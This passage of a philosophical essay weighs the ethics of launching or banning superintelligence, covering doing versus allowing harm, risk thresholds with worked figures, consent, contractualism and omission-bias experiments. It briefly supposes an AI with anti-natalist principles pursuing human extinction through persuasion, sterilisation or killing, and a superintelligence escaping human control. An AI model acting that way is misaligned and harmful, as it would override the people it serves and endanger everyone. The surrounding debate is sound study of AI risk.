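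After releasing a dangerous system, the company would have a further duty to stop the danger it had created. In one example, a woman has put poison in a teapot and can still warn the man who will drink from it. Nathan Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But if five people were about to drink her poison and she could reach them only by driving over an unconscious man, Hanna thinks she must not drive over him. Likewise, the company has a stronger duty to end the danger because it created it, but this does not entitle it to kill other people by releasing another dangerous system to contain the first. If the new system would endanger only people already at risk, and would lower their risk, the company could again use the careful developer's defence.

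### Whether a ban does harm

Matthew Barnett, the commenter who defended Bostrom's focus on people now alive, argues that pausing AI would cause grave harm to billions of them by delaying medical progress. He compares a pause to someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head and stopping her from saving a patient's life. Barnett thinks the gunman harms the patient, and that a government harms patients in the same way if it forcibly stops companies from speeding up medicine. He contrasts both with a person who chooses not to work on medicine.

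Another commenter replied that a delayed cure is a forgone benefit, not a harm done by the people who delayed it. Suppose a scientist is forced to retire a year before she would have found a cure for your cancer. Most people would say that the disease killed you, and you can't sue whoever forced her out, though you can sue the factory whose chemicals gave you the cancer. The commenter didn't deny that the loss matters, but he objected that calling a pause harmful puts an extra burden of proof on its supporters, because people judge policies that do harm more strictly than policies that fail to prevent it.

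Whether you can sue is a poor test. Barnett answered that he would not be able to sue policymakers either, and that the deaths would still be worth preventing. If an AI company killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue it. Saying that the disease caused the deaths doesn't settle much either. In Jeff McMahan's example, a man jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and his enemy pulls it away. The impact with the ground kills him, but most people would say that the enemy killed him too.

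McMahan compared this with a man who learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give a tenth of his income to save people in a poor village. The man stops the payment. He too prevents people from being saved, but he seems only to let them die, because the money was his and had not yet reached them. McMahan concluded that someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm if he provided the protection himself and it either needs more from him or is not yet working. Otherwise, withdrawing it counts as doing harm.

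By this rule, it matters who stops the AI project:

- A company that pauses its own work withholds its own help, and merely allows people to die.
- A government that closes its own AI laboratory does the same.
- A government that bans a private company's work blocks help that somebody else was going to provide, which is closer to pulling away the net.

McMahan designed the rule for existing aid, and a cure for ageing that depends on an unbuilt superintelligence hardly counts as that. Still, other accounts support Barnett to some extent. Matthew Hanser puts blocking a rescue in a category of its own, which he calls preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is usually no worse than letting them die, but worse if the person who blocks the rescue does not own what the victims need. A government normally doesn't own an AI company's computers. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland say that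 someone who removes a barrier to harm *enables* the harm. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

Kamm's reasons for treating letting die more leniently than killing don't help the government much either. She points out that someone you let die loses only life he would have had through your help, and that saving him would interfere with you. But patients would get a cure from the company, not the government, and leaving the company alone would not interfere with the government. So Barnett is right that a ban differs morally from a decision not to do medical research.

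His surgeon is still a misleading comparison, because her operation endangers nobody else. Suppose instead that she is about to cut up a healthy patient to save five others, and a police officer stops her at gunpoint. The five die because the officer blocked their treatment by force, but hardly anyone would say that he wronged them, since they had no claim to organs taken from an unwilling man. In the same way, an officer who closed the road in Rescue II would prevent the jeep from reaching the five people on the beach, and an inspector who shut down the process that produced deadly fumes would keep a life-saving substance from patients. If Foot is right that the driver and the manufacturer may not proceed, these officials only stop them from doing wrong.

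A ban on AI is like the first surgeon's case if the systems are safe and like the second if they are too dangerous to launch, and we cannot tell which from the word "harm". Barnett accepts something close to this when he says his case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low. If the risk is low enough, a ban may seriously wrong people who die waiting. If the risk is high, they have no more claim to the cure than the five patients have to the organs, except that many of them might be willing to share the danger.

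A ban could also be much broader than the danger requires. If a government trying to stop a superintelligence also banned AI systems that could only design drugs, it could not defend that part of the ban by comparing itself to the officer in the operating room.

### Acts and omissions by governments

Perhaps governments should not use the distinction between doing and allowing at all, as the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005). They supposed, as some recent studies had claimed, that each execution deters several murders. A government that abolishes the death penalty would then be choosing a policy under which more innocent people die. They argued that because a government always has to choose some policy, it cannot excuse the extra murders as something it merely failed to prevent.

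On this view, a government is responsible for the deaths its policy leads to, whether it permits a dangerous launch or forbids it. Barnett's opponents could not say that a ban merely forgoes a benefit, nor could Barnett treat the ban as specially harmful. The government would have to compare the expected deaths under each policy, much as a consequentialist would.

Carol Steiker replied the same year in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*. She accepted that governments have special duties to protect people, but denied that this makes failing to deter a murder morally equivalent to carrying out an execution. In her view, an execution is a purposeful killing by the state and, if unjustified, a distinctive injustice. She also warned that the argument would commit its supporters to other brutal punishments if those deterred enough crime.

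Her strongest point does not apply to most decisions about AI, because neither a ban nor a permit is a purposeful killing or a punishment. Her more general point does apply, because a government may be more responsible for what it does than for what it fails to stop others from doing. A government that launched its own superintelligence would then need a stronger justification than one that failed to stop a private launch. But the failure would still be serious, since protecting people from others who endanger them is one of a government's main jobs.

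Sunstein and Vermeule's argument does not help companies either, because a company has no general duty to choose policies for everyone and can usually refrain from launching without doing anything to anyone.

### How many lives could override the duty

In *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, Emet finds an absolute constraint implausible because it would forbid killing one innocent person even if that were the only way to prevent the annihilation of all sentient life in the universe. *Threshold deontologists* hold that constraints may be broken when obeying them would have bad enough consequences.

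There is no agreed threshold for how many lives must be at stake before killing one person is justified. Foot's cases suggest that saving five people is not enough, while Emet's case suggests that saving everyone is. Any exact number between them will look arbitrary, and it is strange that one more person in danger could turn a forbidden killing into a permitted one. Consequentialists regard this as a serious weakness. But people also draw arbitrary lines elsewhere, and uncertainty about where a threshold lies doesn't show that there isn't one.

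For AI, we can treat the threshold as a ratio *T*, the number of deaths a launch must prevent for each death it causes. Suppose some other threat has a chance *B* of killing each person, and a successful launch would remove that threat. As before, *a* is the extinction risk that AI adds. The launch passes the test if (1 − *a*)*B* > *Ta*, that is, if *a* < *B*/(*B* + *T*).

The table applies this formula to the three baselines, using Ord's estimates of extinction risk over a century and the assumption that, without AI, ageing is certain to kill everyone now alive.

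| Threat that a successful launch would remove | Highest acceptable AI risk if *T* is 1 | If *T* is 5 | If *T* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.00001% |
| All non-AI extinction, 7% | 6.5% | 1.4% | 0.007% |
| Ageing, 100% | 50% | 17% | 0.1% |

The first column is for consequentialists who count only the number of deaths. The table ignores the length of people's lives, the loss of future generations and the possibility of waiting, so it is not a complete assessment of whether to launch. Still, the choice of baseline can matter more than the threshold. Replacing natural extinction with ageing as the baseline multiplies the acceptable risk by at least 5,000, while raising *T* from 1 to 1,000 divides it by at most 1,000.

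The threshold could instead be a fixed number of lives, so that people may break a constraint whenever this would save, say, a million. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by just 0.0125 percentage points saves a million lives on average. Almost any AI system that offered some protection against nuclear war or engineered pandemics would then meet the threshold. But so would almost any measure to stop an AI system with a similarly small risk of causing extinction, including seizing the company's property or imprisoning its staff. When both building AI and stopping it could reduce the risk of extinction, a fixed threshold removes nearly every constraint, and people are left comparing the risks.

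A ratio avoids this problem but makes the status of a ban important again. Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year ban would reduce this to 10%. About 620 million people would die during the ban. A launch today would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so about 500 million more of them would die on average with the ban. But the 7.4 billion people who survived the decade would face a 10% risk instead of a 20% one. This would save about 740 million of them on average, so someone who only counts deaths should support the ban.

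However, if the ban counts as killing the people who die waiting, a threshold of five to one forbids it, because the ban saves only about one and a half lives for each person it kills. The same threshold forbids the company to launch today, because launching would cause 1.6 billion deaths on average to save about 500 million people, compared with waiting ten years. The company would then have a duty not to launch, and the government would have a duty not to stop it from launching. These duties do not contradict each other, since the company could hold back voluntarily, but it would be very odd if a government had to let a company wrongly endanger everyone. A deontologist can avoid that result by treating the ban like the police officer's intervention in the operating room, because the ban takes from patients only a cure that the company had no right to pursue in that way.

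## Consent and the imposing of risk on everyone

Anyone who says an AI company has no right to endanger everyone must explain why people may endanger one another in smaller ways every day. A driver on her way to work might kill a cyclist who never agreed to the risk. If people could never expose others to a chance of death without their consent, nobody could drive, and most factories would have to close.

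### How small a risk people may impose

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. In the tradition he was discussing, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Most people would rather lose a penny than face a one-in-a-million chance of being killed, so someone who objects to the theft has no obvious reason to ignore the risk. This makes it hard to defend simply setting a limit, say one in a million, and allowing any risk below it.

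A limit also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, as D'Alessandro points out in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. Suppose the limit is 1%, and people must choose between a launch with a 5% chance of killing everyone and one with a 20% chance. The limit forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the safer one.

Nozick considered letting people impose some risks as long as they compensate either everyone they endanger or only those who get hurt. Compensating only the injured is much cheaper to administer, but people who die can't use the money. Nozick suggested that they could sell the right to such a payment while they were still alive. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or to collect, so an AI company would have to pay everyone in advance. If eight billion people each wanted $10,000 for accepting a 10% chance of death, the company would owe $80 trillion.

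Nozick also asked what people owe someone when they forbid him to do something risky. A man with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive might never have hurt anyone by driving, and now he has to pay for taxis. Nozick thought that the people made safer by the rule should compensate him for this disadvantage. In his view, though, they owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who can no longer use an especially dangerous process but has other profitable work. By this reasoning, people who banned a dangerous AI system would owe its developers nothing, as long as the developers could still earn a living in other ways.

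It is harder to say what they would owe to patients who died during the ban. Nozick's principle seems to give the old no claim, because dying of old age is still normal, whereas the rule against driving leaves the epileptic worse off than most people. One could still borrow the idea behind the principle, that people who gain safety through someone else's loss should share the burden. They could, for example, pay for medical research that endangers nobody.

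Decker uses the driving case to argue that deontologists can hardly oppose AI without hypocrisy. He says that everyone accepts some risk to others, so people can only disagree about which numbers to believe, and that anyone who debates the numbers has already conceded to consequentialism.

He is right that the existence of a risk doesn't settle whether imposing it is wrong, but people can care about probabilities without being consequentialists. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will fix it but has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman causes 0.9 deaths on average, and releasing the gas causes ten. A manager who releases the gas because it would be unfair to put one man in such danger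 has considered the probabilities but not minimised expected deaths.

### What a fair system of risk-taking requires

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what can override it. If a risk were justified whenever its total benefits outweighed its harms, we could endanger one person to benefit another. But if each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, traffic in Stockholm would have to stop, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's journey.

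He therefore looks at whole systems of risks and benefits. The pedestrian may also drive, and so get something in return for the danger. The exchange can also be less direct. A woman might live near a polluting factory whose products she never buys, while using products from another factory that pollutes somebody else's neighbourhood.

A system could benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives safely and gains a great deal. He concludes that others may expose a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage."

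AI development would first have to benefit each person it endangered, and whether it does depends on what it is compared with. If superintelligence would cure ageing, a launch with a 10% risk of killing everyone would give even a healthy 20-year-old a much longer life on average than never launching. But she might do better if people waited for a safer system. Hansson's rule does not specify which alternative to use, though his factory example suggests an answer. If a factory could fit a cheap filter, its owner could not justify the pollution by pointing out that the neighbours would be worse off without the factory. Similarly, an AI company should have to show that people would be better off with a launch now than with a later, safer one.

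The benefits would also have to be shared fairly. A farmer who never uses an AI system would face the same risk from extinction as the company's largest shareholder. For the exchange to be fair to him, he would need some guarantee that he could get the medical treatments, and probably a share of the wealth. A company's promise to benefit humanity would not be enough, because he could not enforce it.

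Driving is also more reciprocal than AI development. Most adults can drive and so impose roughly the same risk that they bear, while only a few companies can build the most dangerous AI systems. Hansson's rule does not require the farmer to have his own AI system, because people can exchange different kinds of risk and benefit, but it does make his share of the benefits more important. Even driving is not fully reciprocal, since, as Nozick noted, a child killed by a car has borne the risk without ever getting the benefit of driving.

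Finally, Hansson's rule requires a company to justify a risk to each person, whereas ordinary risk analysis requires it to show that the total benefits outweigh the total risks. Hansson also thinks that a right can be overridden without being cancelled, so a company that was allowed to impose a risk might still owe something to the people it endangered, such as continued efforts to make the system safer.

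### Whose complaint is stronger

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. When a launch would be better for some people and worse for others, many contractualists look for such rules by comparing one person's complaint with another's, instead of adding up the complaints on each side.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends an *ex ante* version of contractualism, which judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. The *ex post* version judges it by what actually happens to them. Suppose a vaccine would save a million children from losing the sight in one eye but would kill one of them, and nobody can tell which. Each child would otherwise be sure to lose the sight in one eye, and with the vaccine faces only a one-in-a-million chance of death, so the *ex ante* version permits it. But the child who dies loses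 far more than any other child would have lost without the vaccine, so the *ex post* version seems to forbid it, although most people would approve of it.

Both versions have serious problems. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) argues that if actual outcomes count, contractualists can hardly justify the risks that most public policies create, but if only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from adding up costs and benefits. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, adds that *ex ante* views give weight to irrelevant information about who people are. A child whom the vaccine would kill would have an overwhelming complaint if a blood test identified her beforehand, but she would not have that complaint without the test, even though the vaccine would still kill her. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, the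 *ex ante* view also fails to explain why the victims of a permissible risk deserve compensation. If the dead child had no complaint about the vaccine beforehand, it is hard to see why anyone would owe her parents anything.

The *ex ante* view gives a surprising result for AI. Consider a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and an 85-year-old. A launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so a launch in ten years would have about a 3.5% chance. At the death rate that Bostrom uses for healthy 20-year-olds, her risk of dying within ten years is about 0.7%. Suppose the 85-year-old's is 75%. (The true figure varies with health and country.)

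| | 20-year-old | 85-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying within ten years without a launch | 0.7% | 75% |
| Chance of surviving a launch today | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of living another ten years and surviving a launch then | 96% | 24% |
| Better date for this person | In ten years | Today |
| Loss from the other date | 6 percentage points | 66 percentage points |

The AI risk is about 14 times the young woman's ordinary risk of dying in the next decade, but less than a seventh of the old man's. She can complain about launching the AI today and he can complain about waiting, but his complaint is about eleven times as strong. His would still be stronger if his risk of dying within ten years were only 15%.

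The number of young people also makes no difference to this result. If we added up the losses, waiting would be better once healthy 20-year-olds outnumbered 85-year-olds by more than about eleven to one. Comparing complaints one at a time favours the old man even at a thousand to one. So when people's prospects differ, the *ex ante* view can differ sharply from adding up gains and losses. Here it favours the launch, although people often turn to contractualism to protect individuals from being endangered for the common good.

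Her complaint becomes the stronger one when the starting AI risk is above about 48%. At 50%, she would lose 32 percentage points from a launch today, while he would lose 29 from waiting.

The size of the benefit matters too. In the table, surviving a launch is assumed to be worth as much to him as to her, which is roughly true if both would live for another 1,400 years. Suppose instead that a successful launch would add only two years to each life, and that the choice is between launching now and never. If she can otherwise expect 60 more years and he can expect six, a launch with a 10% risk shortens her life expectancy by 4.2 years and lengthens his by 1.2, so she has the stronger complaint.

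Someone might also object that the two complaints are of different kinds. The young woman complains that a company would put her in danger, while the old man complains that people failed to save him. A contractualist who accepts the distinction between doing and allowing harm could give her complaint extra weight, though it would need to count more than eleven times as much to reverse the result in the table. The contractualist could also give her priority because she has had so little life.

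On the *ex post* view, the comparison is much closer. If the launch kills her and she would otherwise have lived to see a safer one, she loses about 1,400 years. He loses about the same if he dies waiting for a system that would have saved him. But if only the outcome counts, someone killed by an AI system that had a one-in-a-million chance of failing has the same complaint as someone killed by one that had a 10% chance, which raises the problem with driving again. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harm people suffer and the risk they have to live with.

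### Who could give permission

All of these comparisons leave out what people want. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has an even stronger duty to avoid such gambles. Unlike the taxi driver, Altman cannot know the odds and has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he would be risking.

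Häggström admits that a new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but this difference matters more than he allows. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the bridge, that passenger might beg the driver to jump. The others could still refuse, and the driver would have to choose between their safety and the patient's life. An AI launch that might cure ageing is more like this case, with the 85-year-old in the patient's position and the 20-year-old in that of the other passengers.

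He does not insist on zero risk, because even crossing a street could lead to a global catastrophe, just as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. But even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He thinks this deserves very serious weight, although he doubts that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can decide the question.

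The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI development that person's *Faust parameter*, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure for himself, but says his is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well above 10%. He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

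He was writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The release did not kill everyone, but that does not show it was acceptable. Hansson describes an engineer who sends a heavy load across a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. Her decision was wrong even if she is lucky and the bridge holds.

Häggström does not think every person should have a veto, because this would stop any large project that affects many people. But he cites Hansson's view that a procedure without a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. He therefore asks instead for collective consent, through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thought no country had held such an election.

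An election would be a great improvement on a decision by a few executives, but it would not give Häggström everything he wants. Most of the people whom an American company endangers cannot vote in American elections. A majority can also vote for a danger that the minority rejects, or for a delay that many old people will not survive. Bostrom worries about delay because, if the people in charge are always too young and healthy to need an early launch, each new group may have its own reasons to wait, and the launch may never come.

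Decker relies on a weaker kind of consent. He believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since people already risk death every day for smaller pleasures. But a person who goes skiing risks mainly his own life, and "some risk" could mean 1% or 50%. Even if Decker is right about most people, their willingness doesn't justify imposing the risk on those who refuse, just as a surgeon may not operate on a conscious patient who *refuses*, even if most other patients would have agreed.

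Philosophers have tried to make hypothetical consent more precise by imagining people who choose rules without knowing who they will be. Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two versions. John Harsanyi assumed that people would have an equal chance of being anyone, so they would choose whatever is best on average. In a population of only 20-year-olds and 85-year-olds with the prospects in the table, they would launch today unless the young outnumbered the old by about eleven to one. John Rawls assumed that people would know nothing about their chances, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. If we judge positions by the chance of survival, the 85-year-old who has to wait is in the worst one, so Rawls's rule favours launching today whatever the ratio of young to old. Hansson doubts that such thought experiments help with real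 risks, because real people know a good deal about who they are.

### The patient's choice

Kulveit made a related objection to Bostrom's comparison between launching superintelligence and having risky heart surgery. A patient decides for himself whether to have an operation, but Kulveit thought Bostrom's analysis gave the patient's wishes no role and left the decision to a utilitarian planner. He also expected people to quote Bostrom's paper as support for speeding up AI, regardless of its caveats.

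Bostrom denied that he was saying who should choose the launch date. A doctor can assess the risks and benefits of an operation and leave the choice to the patient, and one can likewise study how different launch dates would affect people without settling who should choose. He added that the process that determines the actual outcome will probably not be ideal or fully legitimate, so it is useful to ask how people might influence it. He accepted that others might misuse the paper.

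His reply is correct as far as it goes, since analysing a choice does not take it away from anyone. But the analogy fails when the patients disagree, because everyone on Earth would get the same launch date. Choosing the date that is best on average means overriding many people's objections. Consent can also affect which dates are permissible, as well as who chooses among them, just as a surgeon may not operate on someone who has refused, even if the operation would lengthen life on average.

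### When nobody can consent for everyone

If launching an AI system required the agreement of everyone it might kill, one refusal would block the launch. Babies cannot agree, and nobody can give informed consent to a risk that experts put anywhere from under 1% to over 50%. A strict consent requirement would therefore forbid any launch that carries a real risk of extinction.

But the 85-year-old has not consented to a ban either. If every policy that affects people's chances of survival needed unanimous consent, people could neither launch the system nor forbid it. Someone who objects to a launch because people have not consented to it must explain why a ban does not need their consent too.

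The best explanation is that people need others' consent to endanger them, but don't need anyone's consent to refuse being endangered themselves. A heart patient may consent to a risky operation on himself but not on the woman in the next bed, even if he will die unless the surgeon operates on both. If she refuses, she wrongs him no more than the police officer wronged the five patients whose surgeon he stopped.

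This makes consent a better objection to a launch than to a ban, but requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block a launch. If the AI risk were one in a billion and the benefits were huge, a single objector could leave billions of people to die of old age, which almost nobody would accept. Hansson's rule avoids this because the objector would also gain from the launch and have a right to a fair share of the benefits. At a 10% risk, the same rule would give the 20-year-old a reasonable objection to launching now instead of later.

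Where possible, it is better to let people take risks separately. An 85-year-old can volunteer for an experimental drug without endangering anyone else, but a superintelligence that might escape human control would put everyone at risk, whether or not they agreed to it. If AI systems too limited to threaten humanity can help design experimental drugs, the people who most want to gamble can risk their own lives without also risking the lives of the young.

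### Principles that forbid too much

A strict rule against imposing risks has even stranger results when we consider the distant future. D'Alessandro sets out Mogensen and MacAskill's *paralysis argument*, that a strong duty not to do harm would require us to do as little as possible. Even a trip to the shops can delay other people slightly and change when they conceive children, so that different people are born. Those people will suffer, harm others and have descendants who do the same. The trip helps to cause all of this harm and a great deal of good as well, but probably not enough good to outweigh the harm if harm counts for much more. If you stayed at home, other people would suffer instead, but you would only have allowed their suffering, not caused it.

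Mogensen and MacAskill want deontologists either to change their principles or to put much more effort into improving the distant future. They do not claim that people should stay at home. D'Alessandro prefers Unruh's reply, on which causing harm counts extra only when the act raises somebody's risk. A trip to the shops might lead to the birth of a murderer, but it is just as likely to prevent the birth of one, so it does not raise anyone's risk.

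Launching a dangerous AI system is different, because it clearly raises the chance that people now alive will be killed soon. Unruh's reply therefore permits shopping without permitting a company to risk everyone's lives. It is less clear whether a ban raises anyone's risk. The 85-year-old is more likely to die within ten years under a ban than after an immediate launch, but no more likely than if nobody had ever thought of building the system.

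Consent principles can also lead to *anti-natalism*, the view that having children is wrong. In the argument D'Alessandro describes, every life contains serious harms, and a child cannot consent to them before she exists. If it is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without her consent, it is wrong to have her. Remaining childless wrongs nobody, because people who never exist have no rights. If everyone followed this reasoning, humanity would die out within about a century. D'Alessandro worries that a powerful AI system with such principles might try to bring about extinction by persuasion, mass sterilisation or even killing people.

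A strict consent rule is an awkward basis for protecting humanity from AI, because it would also forbid having children and so end humanity more slowly. One reply is that people may act without someone's consent when nobody can ask her and the act is good for her, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. Anti-natalists can answer that the patient would be worse off without the operation, whereas nobody is worse off for never being conceived. A more promising reply is to limit the rule to people who exist or will exist anyway. It would then protect them from one another, and whether to create someone new would be a separate question.

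D'Alessandro also considers giving harms only twice the weight of benefits, so that having a child would be permissible if the good in her life was likely to be at least twice the bad. He points out that this comes closer to consequentialism. It would also make a risky launch easier to justify, since the company would only need to promise each person twice as much as she stood to lose.

Even an anti-natalist has reason to object to the launch. Choosing not to have children kills nobody, while an AI system that caused extinction would kill billions of people who never agreed to the risk.

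## Experiments on how people judge natural and human-caused harm

Many arguments about duties and consent rely on what people think about invented cases, such as the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. Psychologists have asked people about simpler cases, in which two equally severe harms have different causes, and most people treat the cause as relevant. Philosophers disagree about whether this is evidence against the equal-badness claim or a common mistake.

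### The same harm from different causes

*Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments on how people judge natural and human-caused harm. One compared two oil spills that each kill more than 1,200 birds. The oil leaks from a platform in one version and seeps naturally through cracks in the seabed in the other (described in slides by Siegrist, 2018). People judged the harm more negatively when humans had caused it.

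Siegrist and Sütterlin think people's feelings about a type of hazard affect how they judge its results, and they call the resulting decisions biased. But a leaking platform is also a sign that its owner is careless and may let it happen again, which even a welfarist would care about.

In *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) asked 185 people, mostly undergraduates, to compare ten pairs of harms. Each pair had one natural and one artificial harm, matched for severity. People said which was worse and which they would prefer if one had to happen. The table gives the number who chose each harm in four of the pairs. Everyone else was neutral or did not answer.

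| Harm | Natural and artificial causes | Artificial is worse | Natural is worse | Prefer natural | Prefer artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of 30 elderly people | Heatwave, carbon monoxide | 124 | 16 | 79 | 31 |
| Puncture wound | Dog bite, stabbing | 132 | 14 | 114 | 26 |
| Electrical burns | Lightning, power line | 40 | 61 | 86 | 28 |
| Lung cancer | Genes, smoking | 28 | 83 | 81 | 44 |

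In all ten pairs, more people preferred the natural version. In seven, significantly more people also called the artificial version worse. The pair about elderly deaths is closest to the comparison between an asteroid and an AI system, because the same number of people die in both versions. About two-thirds of those who answered thought the carbon monoxide deaths were worse.

The answers about burns and cancer are harder to interpret. More people thought lightning was worse than thought the power line was, and far more found it scarier, but most of those with a preference would still choose lightning. People also tended to prefer genetic lung cancer to lung cancer from smoking, while calling the genetic kind worse. So someone can prefer a natural cause without thinking the human-caused harm is worse.

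The pairs also differ in other ways. A stabbing is usually deliberate, and a smoker has some control over his risk. Rudski and colleagues therefore asked another 91 people about responsibility and outrage. The preference for natural causes remained after allowing for these factors, but ten pairs are too few to rule out responsibility and outrage as explanations.

Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, compared how much money people said they would give to address natural and human-caused problems. They recruited 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum and showed them short headlines about public problems. About half the visitors said how much they would give to help with each problem. For three problems, some visitors read that the cause was natural and others that it was human.

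On average, people offered $18.85 to help dolphins if humans had caused the threat and $6.35 if it was natural. But the offers for threatened Australian mammals were almost the same, at $8.49 and $8.35, and those for skin cancer were $12.97 and $11.40. The cause explained only 1.3% of the variation in people's offers and had no statistically significant effect on support for government action. In an earlier study by Kahneman, Ritov and others, *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, people also offered more when the cause was human, but the difference was not large.

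These sums are a poor guide to how bad people think a loss is. Visitors offered $4.97 to protect sea turtles on the Mexican coast but only $3.48 to protect reptiles there, although turtles are reptiles. Kahneman and Ritov conclude that people use such offers to express an attitude. Someone might therefore offer more for the dolphins because she is angry with whoever endangered them, even if she thinks their deaths would be equally bad whatever the cause.

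### Accepting one risk to remove another

AI could require people to accept a new risk to remove an old one. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, gave 53 students a choice like this. A disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill some children, who are not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students stated the highest death rate from side effects that they thought the government should tolerate in a compulsory vaccination programme.

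Anyone who only wants fewer children to die should accept up to nine deaths from the vaccine. Only 9% of the students answered nine or ten, while 57% answered between one and eight, and 23% would accept no deaths. Some objected that it was wrong for the vaccine to cause deaths, even if it saved more children. Ritov and Baron call this *omission bias*, a tendency to prefer harmful inaction to an equally or less harmful action.

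They then changed one detail, so that the side effects would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. In this version, 47% of the students accepted nine deaths. The vaccine still kills children, but it leaves none of them worse off. Many students, then, objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived, not simply to causing a death.

That objection resembles the *ex post* contractualist's complaint on behalf of the child who dies. On the *ex ante* view, even the original vaccine is acceptable, because it lowers every child's risk beforehand.

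Launching a superintelligence could also expose people to a smaller risk to remove a larger one. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone next week, an AI system that might stop it would be like the vaccine in the second version, since anyone the system killed would have died within days anyway. Ageing is different because, although nearly everyone alive will eventually die of it, an AI system that killed them now would deprive most of them of decades of life.

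In another experiment, students would accept, on average, a vaccine risk of up to about 5.5 in 10,000 to spare their own child a disease risk of 10 in 10,000. This implies a threshold *T* of about 1.8, where *T* is the number of deaths a launch must prevent for each death it causes. Their answers about a vaccination law were similar.

A different question gave much higher thresholds. Ritov and Baron told 40 people how many children out of 100,000 would die from a vaccine, then asked how many flu deaths would make them vaccinate their child.

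| Deaths from the vaccine per 100,000 | Average number of flu deaths required | Implied *T* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,584 | 258 |
| 100 | 4,316 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 10,693 | 11 |

A few people who demanded enormous numbers may have raised these averages, but the answers still vary too much to settle what *T* should be. If a successful launch would prevent all deaths from ageing, the earlier formula gives a maximum acceptable AI risk of about 36% when *T* is 1.8 but only 0.4% when *T* is 258.

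### How far the vaccine resembles AI

The parents in these experiments cannot wait for a safer vaccine, whereas people may be able to wait for safer AI. The parents also know the exact odds, while experts' estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of more than 50. Merely mentioning missing information made students more cautious, even though the overall risk stayed the same. When Ritov and Baron said that only some children were vulnerable to the vaccine, but that nobody could test for this, the average risk students accepted for their own child fell from 5.5 to 4.4 in 10,000. It fell to 3.2 when the researchers also described a chemical in the body that made those children vulnerable.

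Ritov and Baron regard this extra caution as a mistake because the parents could not get the missing information. With AI, delay might allow researchers to find out whether a system is dangerous, so the same caution could be sensible.

The vaccine also puts each child at risk separately, so nearly all children still grow up. An AI system that caused extinction would kill everyone at once and leave no later generations. People who accept a vaccine with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing each child need not accept a one-in-10,000 chance of losing all children, even though the expected number of deaths among children now alive is the same.

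It is also less obvious which choice counts as inaction. Launching a system is an action, so omission bias should make a company's staff reluctant to launch. But banning a system is also an action, so the same bias could make government officials reluctant to interfere, especially if the ban would delay a cure. Ritov and Baron add that people are sometimes biased towards action instead when the decision-maker is in a position of responsibility.

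### Whether omission bias is real

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether reluctance to vaccinate shows a bias towards inaction. Ritov and Baron's first experiment gives some reason for doubt, because the answer that minimises deaths was at the top of the scale, so most careless or confused answers would look like omission bias. But confusion cannot easily explain why many more students chose the top answer when the vaccine killed only children who would have died anyway.

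Fewer people favour inaction when they simply choose between two options. In an experiment that Ritov and Baron describe, the psychologists Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron asked people about a disease with a 20% chance of killing a patient and a treatment with a 15% chance. In 13% of cases, they refused the treatment because they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. When the two risks were swapped, they chose the more dangerous treatment in only 2% of cases.

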